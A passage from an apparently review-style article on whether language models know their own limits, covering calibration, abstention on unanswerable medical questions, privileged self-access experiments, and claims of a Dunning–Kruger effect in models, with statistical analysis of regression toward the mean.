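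Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers attributed to themselves than in answers attributed to the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users, would have had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as a sign that the answer is right. That inference would be reasonable for answers the model had really chosen, but the multiple-choice experiment made it look worse by planting answers that the model would often have rejected.

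The result also gives some support to the view that models have usable knowledge, since the same model judged the same answers better when the layout was changed. But it is hard to call this self-knowledge, because the model judges best when nothing marks the answer as its own. It is then using knowledge of the subject, which it could apply equally well to anyone's answer.

### Questions with no right answer

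Someone with good self-knowledge should notice when they can't answer a question. In 2025, Maxime Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. Their test, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 questions, most of them in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The last option is correct for 162 questions, including 100 about a fictional organ and some that refer to a missing image.

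Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) report in *Jev in Medicine* that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of these 162 questions. They also ran the test on newer systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 94.6% of the questions that had an ordinary right answer, but recognised only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones. It made 237 errors over the whole test, and in 180 of them it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%.

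The models were not told that some questions were unanswerable, and exams often don't penalise guessing. When Griot and colleagues warned GPT-4o of this possibility in their prompts, it recognised between 44.4% and 51.8% of the unanswerable questions. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports 56.2% for GPT-5.5 with a prompt that also asked whether the model needed more information. GPT-6 Sol is the newer model, so its much lower rate probably reflects the prompt more than its ability.

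The same paper argues that metacognition consists of several abilities, which a model can have to different degrees. GPT-5.5's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.819) and had low calibration error (ECE 0.062). Yet the model missed over 40% of the unanswerable questions. Griot's result is therefore good evidence that models overlook gaps unless prompted to look for them, but weaker evidence that their confidence contains no information.

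Models' responses to warnings don't establish that they have self-knowledge either. Abstaining more often on unanswerable questions is an improvement only if the model still answers the questions it can, and GPT-4o often failed to do so in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

The wording of the option to abstain also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions that offered "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance" as the way to reject the other options. The models favoured some phrases over others, and even with written reasoning they did not consistently choose "I need assistance" more often than chance. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which looked beyond medicine, found that abstention did not improve with model size, and that training models to reason made their answers more accurate but their abstention worse. A carefully written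 instruction improved abstention.

### Asking about effort and ability

If a model's stated confidence directly measured its chance of being right, it should predict errors at least as well as the model's answers to related questions do. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models and 38 tasks, from coding and maths to recognising emotions. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities taken from psychological research on how people appraise situations: effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals.

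For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and task difficulty. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results makes this gap look somewhat larger than it would be in use. Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals were of little use.

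Considering effort before answering also helped some models decide when to abstain. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after considering its confidence and 39.4% after considering effort. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0% after considering effort.

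Sceptics can read this as evidence that each word brings up its own associations from human writing. "Confidence" may call up the assured tone of people giving answers, and "effort" the difficulty of the task. A defender can reply that the ratings contain information about errors, and that the wording only affects how much of it the model expresses. Effort ratings still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for text length and external difficulty ratings. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as expected if the ratings depended partly on the model's own ability. The researchers call this preliminary evidence of monitoring and leave open whether the models have any special access to their own states.

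### The privileged-access test

Privileged access means having information about oneself that an equally well-informed outsider lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward*. They recorded how a model behaved on many prompts and trained it to predict properties of its own responses. They then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the second model can.

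The researchers asked models hypothetical questions about their own responses. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the next number in its response would be odd or even, and whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained models on six sets of prompts and tested them on six others.

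On the new prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More training examples did not close it.

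Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then works out the property they asked about.

The ability was narrow. Trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character of a story they would write or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

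Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access at all. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. A model's probabilities show directly which sentence it favours:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Here $P(S_1)$ and $P(S_2)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The researchers also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and calculated a second score, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of its replies. If a model has access to its own knowledge of grammar, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should match its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than it matches another model's.

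Similar models have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself, so a model's replies could match its own probabilities best without self-knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins, such as versions of one model that differ only in the random numbers used to start training, and controlled statistically for similarity. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between scores based on replies and scores based on probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance on both measures, so they had understood the questions. A simpler experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

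### Why the two results differ

Training accounts for part of the difference. Binder and colleagues trained their models on 30,000 examples of self-prediction, whereas Song and colleagues tested models without this training. Before the training, the self-predictions of Binder's models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The two studies therefore largely agree about models without special training.

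The choice of outside model also matters. Binder and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-4o, which a different company built and trained on different data. GPT-4o might predict Llama poorly because the two models work differently, and a near-twin of Llama might have done as well as Llama. The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't rule this out, because a near-twin given the same extra training might have changed in the same way.

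Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. On this account, a model can predict its response by using the same machinery that would produce it, without being aware of how that machinery works. *Can LLMs Introspect?* likewise separates privileged access from second-order computation, in which a model represents its own processing. In one experiment it discusses, researchers trained models to make choices using random weights, for example on a product's features, and then asked them for the weights in a separate conversation. Other models could not guess the weights, so the trained models' answers are evidence of privileged access. But training may also have stored the weights as a fact about the model, which it could then recall without monitoring its decisions.

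### Later tests

Later studies have also produced mixed results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature, or degree of randomness, at which a sentence was generated. Some models judged their own sentences, and others judged the same sentences. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.

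*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model could see, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a test closer to Binder's and found no advantage for self-prediction. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how a change in the prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

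Predicting whether an answer is right is a harder test of self-knowledge than predicting its second character. A model can in principle predict what it would write by simulating the response, but whether the response is true depends on the world. An outsider who knows more about the subject may therefore be the better judge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 72B predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right better than Llama did. When each model saw only the question, the two were about equally good at predicting Llama's success, and also at predicting Qwen's.

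The main exception is the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on disputed factual questions. They measured it with probes, so the result does not show that the same information reaches the model's stated confidence.

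## The view that models show a Dunning–Kruger effect

Several groups of researchers report that language models are most overconfident where they perform worst, much like the weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's tests. They call this a Dunning–Kruger effect or liken it to one. Some compare weak models with strong models. Others study one model at a time and compare subjects on which it performs badly with subjects on which it performs well, or its less confident answers with its more confident ones. A model can show the pattern in one comparison and not in another, and studies have reached opposite conclusions about which models show the effect.

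In an early study, *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) put 40 questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Bard and three sizes of Llama 2. The questions covered popular misconceptions, mathematics and logical reasoning from the US law school admission test. Each model rated its confidence before and after answering. GPT-4 gave high ratings on all 40 questions and got 15 wrong. Before answering, Llama 2 13B gave high ratings on 28 questions, of which it got 23 wrong. Claude 2 did better. After answering, it gave high ratings to 18 answers, of which 14 were right, and low ratings to 14 answers, all of them wrong. Singh and colleagues likened the confident mistakes to the Dunning–Kruger effect but cautioned that their results were not definitive evidence of it. Later studies used thousands of questions and defined the pattern more precisely.

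### Weak models compared with strong models

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models on four sets of questions: exam questions in 57 subjects, trivia, school science, and everyday situations for which the model had to pick the right continuation. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each set, for a total of 24,000 answers. Each model was asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and could write out its reasoning first.

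| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 0.726 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was by far the least accurate model and the most overconfident. On trivia, it answered 3.9% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 97.9%. Ghosh and Panday conclude that overconfidence rises as competence falls, as it does in people. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was both more accurate and more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the conclusion depends heavily on Kimi K2. Kimi K2's accuracy on the everyday situations was 6.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

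Ghosh and Panday present Claude Haiku 4.5 as a model that avoids the problem. On science questions, its average confidence was 93.7% and its accuracy 92.6%. On the everyday situations it was underconfident, with 74.0% confidence and 82.9% accuracy, which they compare to the humility of human experts. They also note that its confidence varied the most from answer to answer, but the standard deviation they report, 41 points, is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 86. Haiku was still badly overconfident on trivia, with 88.2% confidence and 45.9% accuracy.

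These averages show the pattern but don't support Kruger and Dunning's explanation that poor performers are also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness was weak for all four models. It was 0.10 for Kimi K2 and lowest, at 0.01, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model.

In the table, three of the four models have nearly the same confidence and differ only in accuracy. Other studies find that weaker models are also more confident. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 professional fact-checking organisations had already assessed. Their four prompt styles imitated how citizens and professional fact-checkers would put a claim to a model. Smaller models were highly confident, more so than larger ones, but less accurate. This is closer to the popular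 version of the effect than to Kruger and Dunning's own results, in which weak students still rated themselves lower than strong students did.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* reports a similar pattern in 12 models, most of them released in 2023 or 2024. The four least accurate models got 46% to 51% of the questions right and were overconfident by about 30 to 34 percentage points. The three most accurate were underconfident. GPT-4o, for instance, was right 73.8% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. There were exceptions, such as the older GPT-4, which came fourth in accuracy but had an average confidence of 84%.

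The clinical results also give Kruger and Dunning's explanation some support. The six best models averaged 72.5% confidence when they were right and 69.4% when they were wrong. For the six worst, the figures were 79.6% and 79.5%. The weaker models' confidence was therefore almost useless for finding errors, and the best models' confidence was only slightly more useful.

A better test of the explanation would separate judging from doing, as Kruger and Dunning did when they had weak and strong students grade the same papers. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran a comparable experiment with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. Each model first estimated its chance of completing a task from the description alone.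 On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time and was overconfident by 13 points. Tmax-9B had a success rate of 55.1% and was overconfident by 22 points, while the figures for Qwen3.5-9B were 42.0% and 38 points. On a harder set, all three lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

For the judging test, Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, had every model score the same attempts, and checked whether the attempt each model scored highest had succeeded. Choosing at random would find a successful attempt 42.0% of the time, and perfect judgement would find one 85.0% of the time. GLM-5.2 found one 64.6% of the time, Tmax-9B 55.4% and Qwen3.5-9B 54.2%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes. The weaker agents were therefore worse at both producing good work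 and recognising it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered just three models, two of them closely related.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) comes closer to Kruger and Dunning's original measure, in which students rated themselves against others. It compares the scores models gave their own business risk assessments with the scores other models gave the same work. Models with weaker output favoured themselves more, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did well, scored their own work below the other models' consensus. The top quarter of Kruger and Dunning's students also underrated themselves.

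### Strong and weak subjects within one model

Companies train their models differently, so a weak model may be overconfident for reasons unrelated to its weakness. Comparing one model across subjects avoids this problem. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) does this with multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, such as which kinds of variable start with a dollar sign in Perl. It covers six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1.

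The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a score between 0 and 1 with each answer, and they averaged these scores over all the questions about a language. For relative confidence, they showed the model two questions at a time and asked which it was more confident of answering. These comparisons are meant to avoid the unreliability of stated percentages.

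To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used Elo, the rating system for chess players, and treated each comparison as a match between two questions. Every question starts with a rating of 1,000. If questions $i$ and $j$ have ratings $S_i$ and $S_j$, the expected chance that the model prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_j - S_i)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. A question rated 1,200 should beat one rated 1,000 about 76% of the time, so both ratings move about three times as far if it loses as if it wins. The researchers repeated the procedure with TrueSkill, a similar system that also records how uncertain each rating is. They then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, and averaged them for each language. These averages show which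 languages the model is more confident in, but they are not probabilities of being right.

Models were most overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript they were better calibrated or even underconfident. The paper reports this pattern for both measures of confidence. The evidence for it is in the plots, because the main correlation tables use the difference between absolute and relative confidence instead of overconfidence.

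The paper also considers which explanations of the human effect could apply to a model. People may overrate themselves because they hold flattering beliefs about their abilities or have no incentive to be accurate, but the researchers think neither reason applies to models. They think Kruger and Dunning's explanation might, since learning to do a task could include learning to tell whether it has been done well. They suggest training models in different ways and checking whether performance and self-assessment always improve together. They leave open whether the pattern has a cognitive cause or is purely statistical.

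Questions about COBOL and Python differ in content as well as in how well models know the language. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, removed the difference in content by asking the same questions in English and 13 other languages. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained further to return a probability for each option so that other software can act on it. Confidence in this study is therefore the probability a model assigns to its answer, rather than a confidence level it states.

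In English, the models' average confidence was only 0.4 points above their accuracy. In the other languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by 1.8. Accuracy fell most in Tamil, by 7.8 points, while confidence there fell by 5.0. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. It grew little on average, but it grew a lot where models lost most of their knowledge. For models built on Qwen3.8, accuracy on knowledge questions was 33 points lower in Tamil than in English, and overconfidence was 12.3 points higher. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so overconfidence did not grow.

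The models were also worse at discrimination, or separating right answers from wrong ones, in Tamil. Their average AUROC was 0.895 on the English questions and 0.853 on the same questions in Tamil. Kruger and Dunning's explanation would predict this drop, although the models kept most of their ability to discriminate.

Specialist medicine provides a more extreme case. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares the stated confidence of five recent models on two standard sets of medical questions and one specialist set. The models got between 87% and 96% right on the standard sets and between 30.5% and 57.5% right on the specialist set. On one standard set, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.87, but these fell to between 0.53 and 0.61 on the specialist set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC on the specialist set was 0.41, which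 means that it tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Lack of knowledge can't explain all of this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 got at least 90% of the standard questions right, but on those questions too, their confidence figures distinguished correct answers from mistakes little better than chance.

### More and less confident answers within one model

Economists and computer scientists have also used the name "Dunning–Kruger effect" for a pattern among individual questions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and combined them using logical rules, such as "if place A is in place B and B is in place C, then A is in C". GPT-4o turned the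 results into questions beginning "Is it true that". Each model answered, explained its reasoning and gave the probability that its answer was right.

The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy from stated confidence $c$:

$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (c - 1)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the predicted accuracy when the model gives 100% confidence, and $\beta_1$, which they call the confidence gradient, shows how quickly accuracy falls as confidence falls. Subtracting predicted accuracy from confidence gives the overconfidence at each level:

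$$c - \text{accuracy}(c) = (1 - \beta_0) + (\beta_1 - 1)(1 - c)$$

If the gradient is 1, overconfidence is the same at every level of confidence. As confidence falls, overconfidence grows if the gradient is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

For a human comparison, Sun and colleagues selected 2,000 of the questions, checked them by hand for ambiguity and recruited people online to answer ten each. The main analysis used 545 participants. Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the payment rule rewarded honest ratings. Software drew a random number from the same range. If the number was below the person's rating, they won a bonus if their answer was right. If it was above, they had that percentage chance of winning the bonus. For example, if someone with a 60% chance of being right claimed 90% and the software drew 80, they would have a 60% chance of the bonus instead of the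 80% chance an honest rating would have given them.

The participants got 66% of the questions right, with an average confidence of 70%. On the same questions, GPT-4o got 68% right with 94% confidence, and o1 got 81% right with 96%. People were therefore much better calibrated on average than GPT-4o, which was almost equally accurate. They rated their confidence at 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, admitting that they were guessing.

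People who claimed to be certain were wrong about 19% of the time, compared with about 16% for GPT-4o. People and GPT-4o differed more at lower confidence. On these questions, when confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 26 points for GPT-4o and o1, but only about 5 points for people. According to the fitted lines, GPT-4o's overconfidence rose to about 33 points at 90% confidence, while people's fell to about 14. At 50% confidence, people were slightly underconfident.

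Sun and colleagues call this a "stark manifestation" of the Dunning–Kruger effect. They suggest that a person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realise that they know little about Roman history, whereas a model has no mechanism for noticing what was missing from its training data. It therefore picks the answer that best fits what it has learned and judges its accuracy on the same basis. The claim that models have no such mechanism seems too strong, because the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues often predicted failure on factual questions before a model had answered.

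Calling this pattern a Dunning–Kruger effect is also debatable. Kruger and Dunning sorted people by performance, whereas the confidence gradient sorts answers by the model's confidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the same result as an "inverted" Dunning–Kruger pattern, because people become less biased when they are uncertain, while models become more biased.

Sorting questions by difficulty is closer to the original idea. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with questions whose answers count as right if they fall within a set distance of the true value. Shrinking that distance made the task harder, and overconfidence grew because the models did not lower their confidence enough. Their average stated confidence across all the paper's question sets was 88%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which larger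 models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones (the hard–easy effect), while smaller models were overconfident on both.

### Which models have the effect

The different comparisons lead to contradictory claims. Ghosh and Panday attribute the effect to the weakest model they tested. Sun and colleagues say that it is stronger in more advanced models, because GPT-4o and o1 had the steepest gradients. Both claims can be checked against the results for the five models on all 10,000 questions:

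| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Confidence gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 | 1.46 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 2.77 |

Average overconfidence follows the pattern that Ghosh and Panday describe. GPT-3.5 is the least accurate and most overconfident model, and o1 is the most accurate and least overconfident. But o1 has the strongest effect of the five when the effect is measured by confidence gradient. Llama 3.2, the second most overconfident on average, has a gradient below 1, so its overconfidence shrinks as its confidence falls, as it does in people.

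When researchers compare models, the Dunning–Kruger effect is a relationship across the whole group, so no single model can have it. Kimi K2 is very overconfident, but researchers need the other three models to show that overconfidence rises as accuracy falls. A confidence gradient, by contrast, is measured within one model and depends on how widely that model's confidence figures vary. GPT-4o's figures vary so little that a 10-point drop is unusual and indicates much harder questions. People use the whole range from 50% to 100%, so the same drop in their confidence means little.

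A steep gradient can therefore also be a good sign. In their supplementary material, Sun and colleagues interpret it as indicating a stronger relationship between confidence and performance. On the 2,000 shared questions, confidence accounted for 9% of the variation in whether GPT-4o's answers were right, compared with 5% for people. GPT-4o's confidence ratings were much too high, but they were slightly more informative than people's about which answers were wrong.

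The gradient also depends on how the researchers ask for confidence. Sun and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in its facts and in its reasoning separately, then multiplied the two probabilities. The gradients fell to 1.54 for GPT-4o and 1.64 for o1. GPT-3.5's fell from 1.36 to 0.30, which reversed its pattern.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, the study of programming languages, contains a similar conflict. Its abstract states that less competent models show a stronger bias, and Mistral and Phi-3 did overestimate their performance more than GPT-4o. But when comparing languages, it reports that the effect is less apparent in these two small models, because they did badly and overestimated their performance in general. A model that is overconfident in every language has no stronger languages, where its confidence is accurate, to compare with its weaker ones.

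### Why the pattern could matter in use

Ghosh and Panday argue that models showing this pattern, whatever its cause, are particularly dangerous because they give high confidence when they are most likely to be wrong. Accepting only Kimi K2's answers above 90% confidence, for example, would provide almost no protection, since only 24% of those answers were right. Ghosh and Panday recommend that anyone choosing a model compare calibration as well as accuracy.

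Small models were less accurate but highly confident in tests by Qazi and colleagues, who are concerned because organisations with little money tend to choose them. The differences in performance were largest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South. A small fact-checking organisation in a poorer country could therefore get worse answers than a well-funded newsroom, with less warning that they might be wrong.

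Small models also appeal to developers who want an agent to run cheaply on a user's device and pass difficult tasks to a stronger model. The agent has to recognise which tasks are too difficult for it. On one task in the experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A program that relied on Qwen3.5-9B's estimate would have kept the task on the small model.

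Sun and colleagues expect overconfidence to persist as models become more knowledgeable, although buying a better model should reduce it if it mainly affects weak models. They warn that overconfidence is harmful wherever people decide how much to invest based on how likely they think they are to succeed. In a second experiment, they found that seeing a model's answers made people more accurate but also more overconfident.

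The differences between subjects and languages create a risk even with a single, well-tested model. Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each decision model so that the answers above it were 95% accurate in English. At the same threshold in Tamil, accuracy was 90%, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled. A developer who tested only in English would not have seen this, and setting a new threshold for Tamil required Tamil test questions with known answers. Restoring 95% accuracy also meant accepting only 60% of the Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English.

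## Whether the pattern is more than an effect of difficulty

Suppose two models give 95% confidence to every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 40%. The first is overconfident by 5 percentage points and the second by 55. This 50-point gap comes entirely from their difference in accuracy. The models don't differ in self-knowledge, since both have an AUROC of 0.5, yet the result looks like a strong Dunning–Kruger effect.

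In tests by Ghosh and Panday, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99.9% on each of three sets of questions, but its accuracy was 92.0% on school science, 82.1% on exam questions and 60.3% on trivia. Its overconfidence therefore rose from 8 points to 18 and then to 40. It was most overconfident where it did worst, but only because its confidence stayed the same as its accuracy fell.

### Why overconfidence falls as accuracy rises

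Confidence usually responds to difficulty at least a little. Suppose that average confidence rises in a straight line with accuracy $p$:

$$\text{confidence}(p) = a + b\,p$$

Here $a$ is the confidence that goes with getting everything wrong, and $b$ is how much confidence rises for each point of accuracy. Subtracting accuracy gives the overconfidence:

$$\text{confidence}(p) - p = a - (1 - b)\,p$$

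If $b$ is below 1, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, whatever the reason for the low $b$. It reaches zero at $p = a/(1-b)$, and above that point confidence is too low. A researcher who tests both hard and easy questions will therefore tend to find the hard–easy effect, while one who tests only hard questions will find overconfidence that shrinks as performance improves. In the example of the two models, $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.

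The slope of the best-fitting line depends on the correlation $r$ between confidence and accuracy, and on how widely each of them varies:

$$b = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{confidence}}}{\sigma_{\text{accuracy}}}$$

If confidence and accuracy vary equally widely, any correlation below 1 makes $b$ less than 1. This is regression toward the mean. People or models chosen for very low accuracy tend to have less extreme confidence. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the Lifespan*, argue that the hard–easy effect follows whenever estimates are imperfectly correlated with performance. The effect also requires that confidence not vary much more widely than accuracy, but this is rarely a problem for models whose confidence figures cluster near the top of the scale.

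Kruger and Dunning's students had very low values of $b$. Dividing the difference between the top and bottom quarters' self-estimates by the difference between their actual percentiles gives 0.08 for logical reasoning, 0.11 for grammar and 0.34 for logic puzzles. The models that Du and colleagues tested in Tamil had a higher $b$, 0.64, because their confidence fell by 5.0 points from its level in English while their accuracy fell by 7.8. Their overconfidence still grew, since confidence fell less than accuracy.

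Finding that overconfidence grows as accuracy falls therefore shows only that $b$ is below 1. Kruger and Dunning's explanation also requires weak performers to be worse than strong ones at judging their own answers. Psychologists have been testing this in people for more than twenty years, and their methods can also be used on models.

### The dispute about people

In *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002), Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller attributed the pattern to regression toward the mean combined with the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above average. Regression alone would make weak students overrate themselves about as much as strong students underrated themselves. The better-than-average effect raises everyone's estimate, which enlarges the error at the bottom and shrinks it at the top. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed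 either factor, the errors were no longer lopsided. They also tested several other variables and found no evidence that any of them linked low scores to large errors.

Luck in test scores makes the pattern stronger. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The Persistent Irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, point out that researchers typically use one test score twice, to rank people by ability and to work out how far they overestimated themselves. An unlucky student is more likely to land in the bottom quarter and to appear to have overestimated their score. On a 20-question test, a student with an even chance on each question will typically score about 11 percentage points above or below 50% by luck. A model that answers 1,500 such questions will typically be off by only 1.3 points. Large tests of models therefore mostly avoid this problem, but not the effect of a low $b$.

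If the better-than-average effect shapes the pattern, the pattern should change when people stop thinking they are above average. Katherine Burson and colleagues tested this in a 2006 study that McIntosh and Della Sala describe. Burson's team made quiz questions harder by requiring very precise answers, and people became pessimistic about how they ranked against others. The worst performers' estimates were then fairly accurate, while the best performers greatly underestimated themselves. This result is hard to reconcile with Kruger and Dunning's explanation, under which the most skilled people shouldn't become the worst judges of themselves when a quiz gets harder.

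In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 members of the public, looking for signs of poor insight that regression alone would not produce. If people with low scores had less insight, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the line relating self-ratings to scores, and the line might bend. They concluded that people misjudged their intelligence to the same degree at every level. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they had converted the self-ratings before comparing them with the test scores. A reply, *Still No Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reanalysed the data with the conversion Hiller recommended and again found no support for the Dunning–Kruger hypothesis.

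The best statistical evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation comes from a much larger study. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, repeated the grammar and logical reasoning tests with about 3,500 people each. They assumed that people combine a prior belief about their ability with their impressions of how each answer went, and that these impressions are sometimes wrong. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, and the person misjudges answers with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that they believe it is right is

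$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,q$$

This is the same straight line as before, with $a = \varepsilon$ and $b = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. Suppose everyone misjudges 40% of their answers and estimates their score by counting the answers they believe are right. Someone who gets 20% right will expect 44%, and someone who gets 80% right will expect 56%. The weak performer overestimates and the strong one underestimates, although they are equally good at judging their answers. In the full model, prior beliefs pull the estimates of weak and strong performers even closer together.

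Jansen and colleagues then compared a version in which $\varepsilon$ is the same for everyone with one in which it falls as the score rises. For grammar, the best constant value was 0.40, and the falling value went from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logical reasoning, the best constant value was 0.45, and the falling value went from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.35. The version with a falling $\varepsilon$ fitted better on both tests, with strong statistical evidence, but it reduced the sum of squared errors by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logical reasoning. Weak performers were probably worse at judging their answers, but this accounted for little of the overall pattern.

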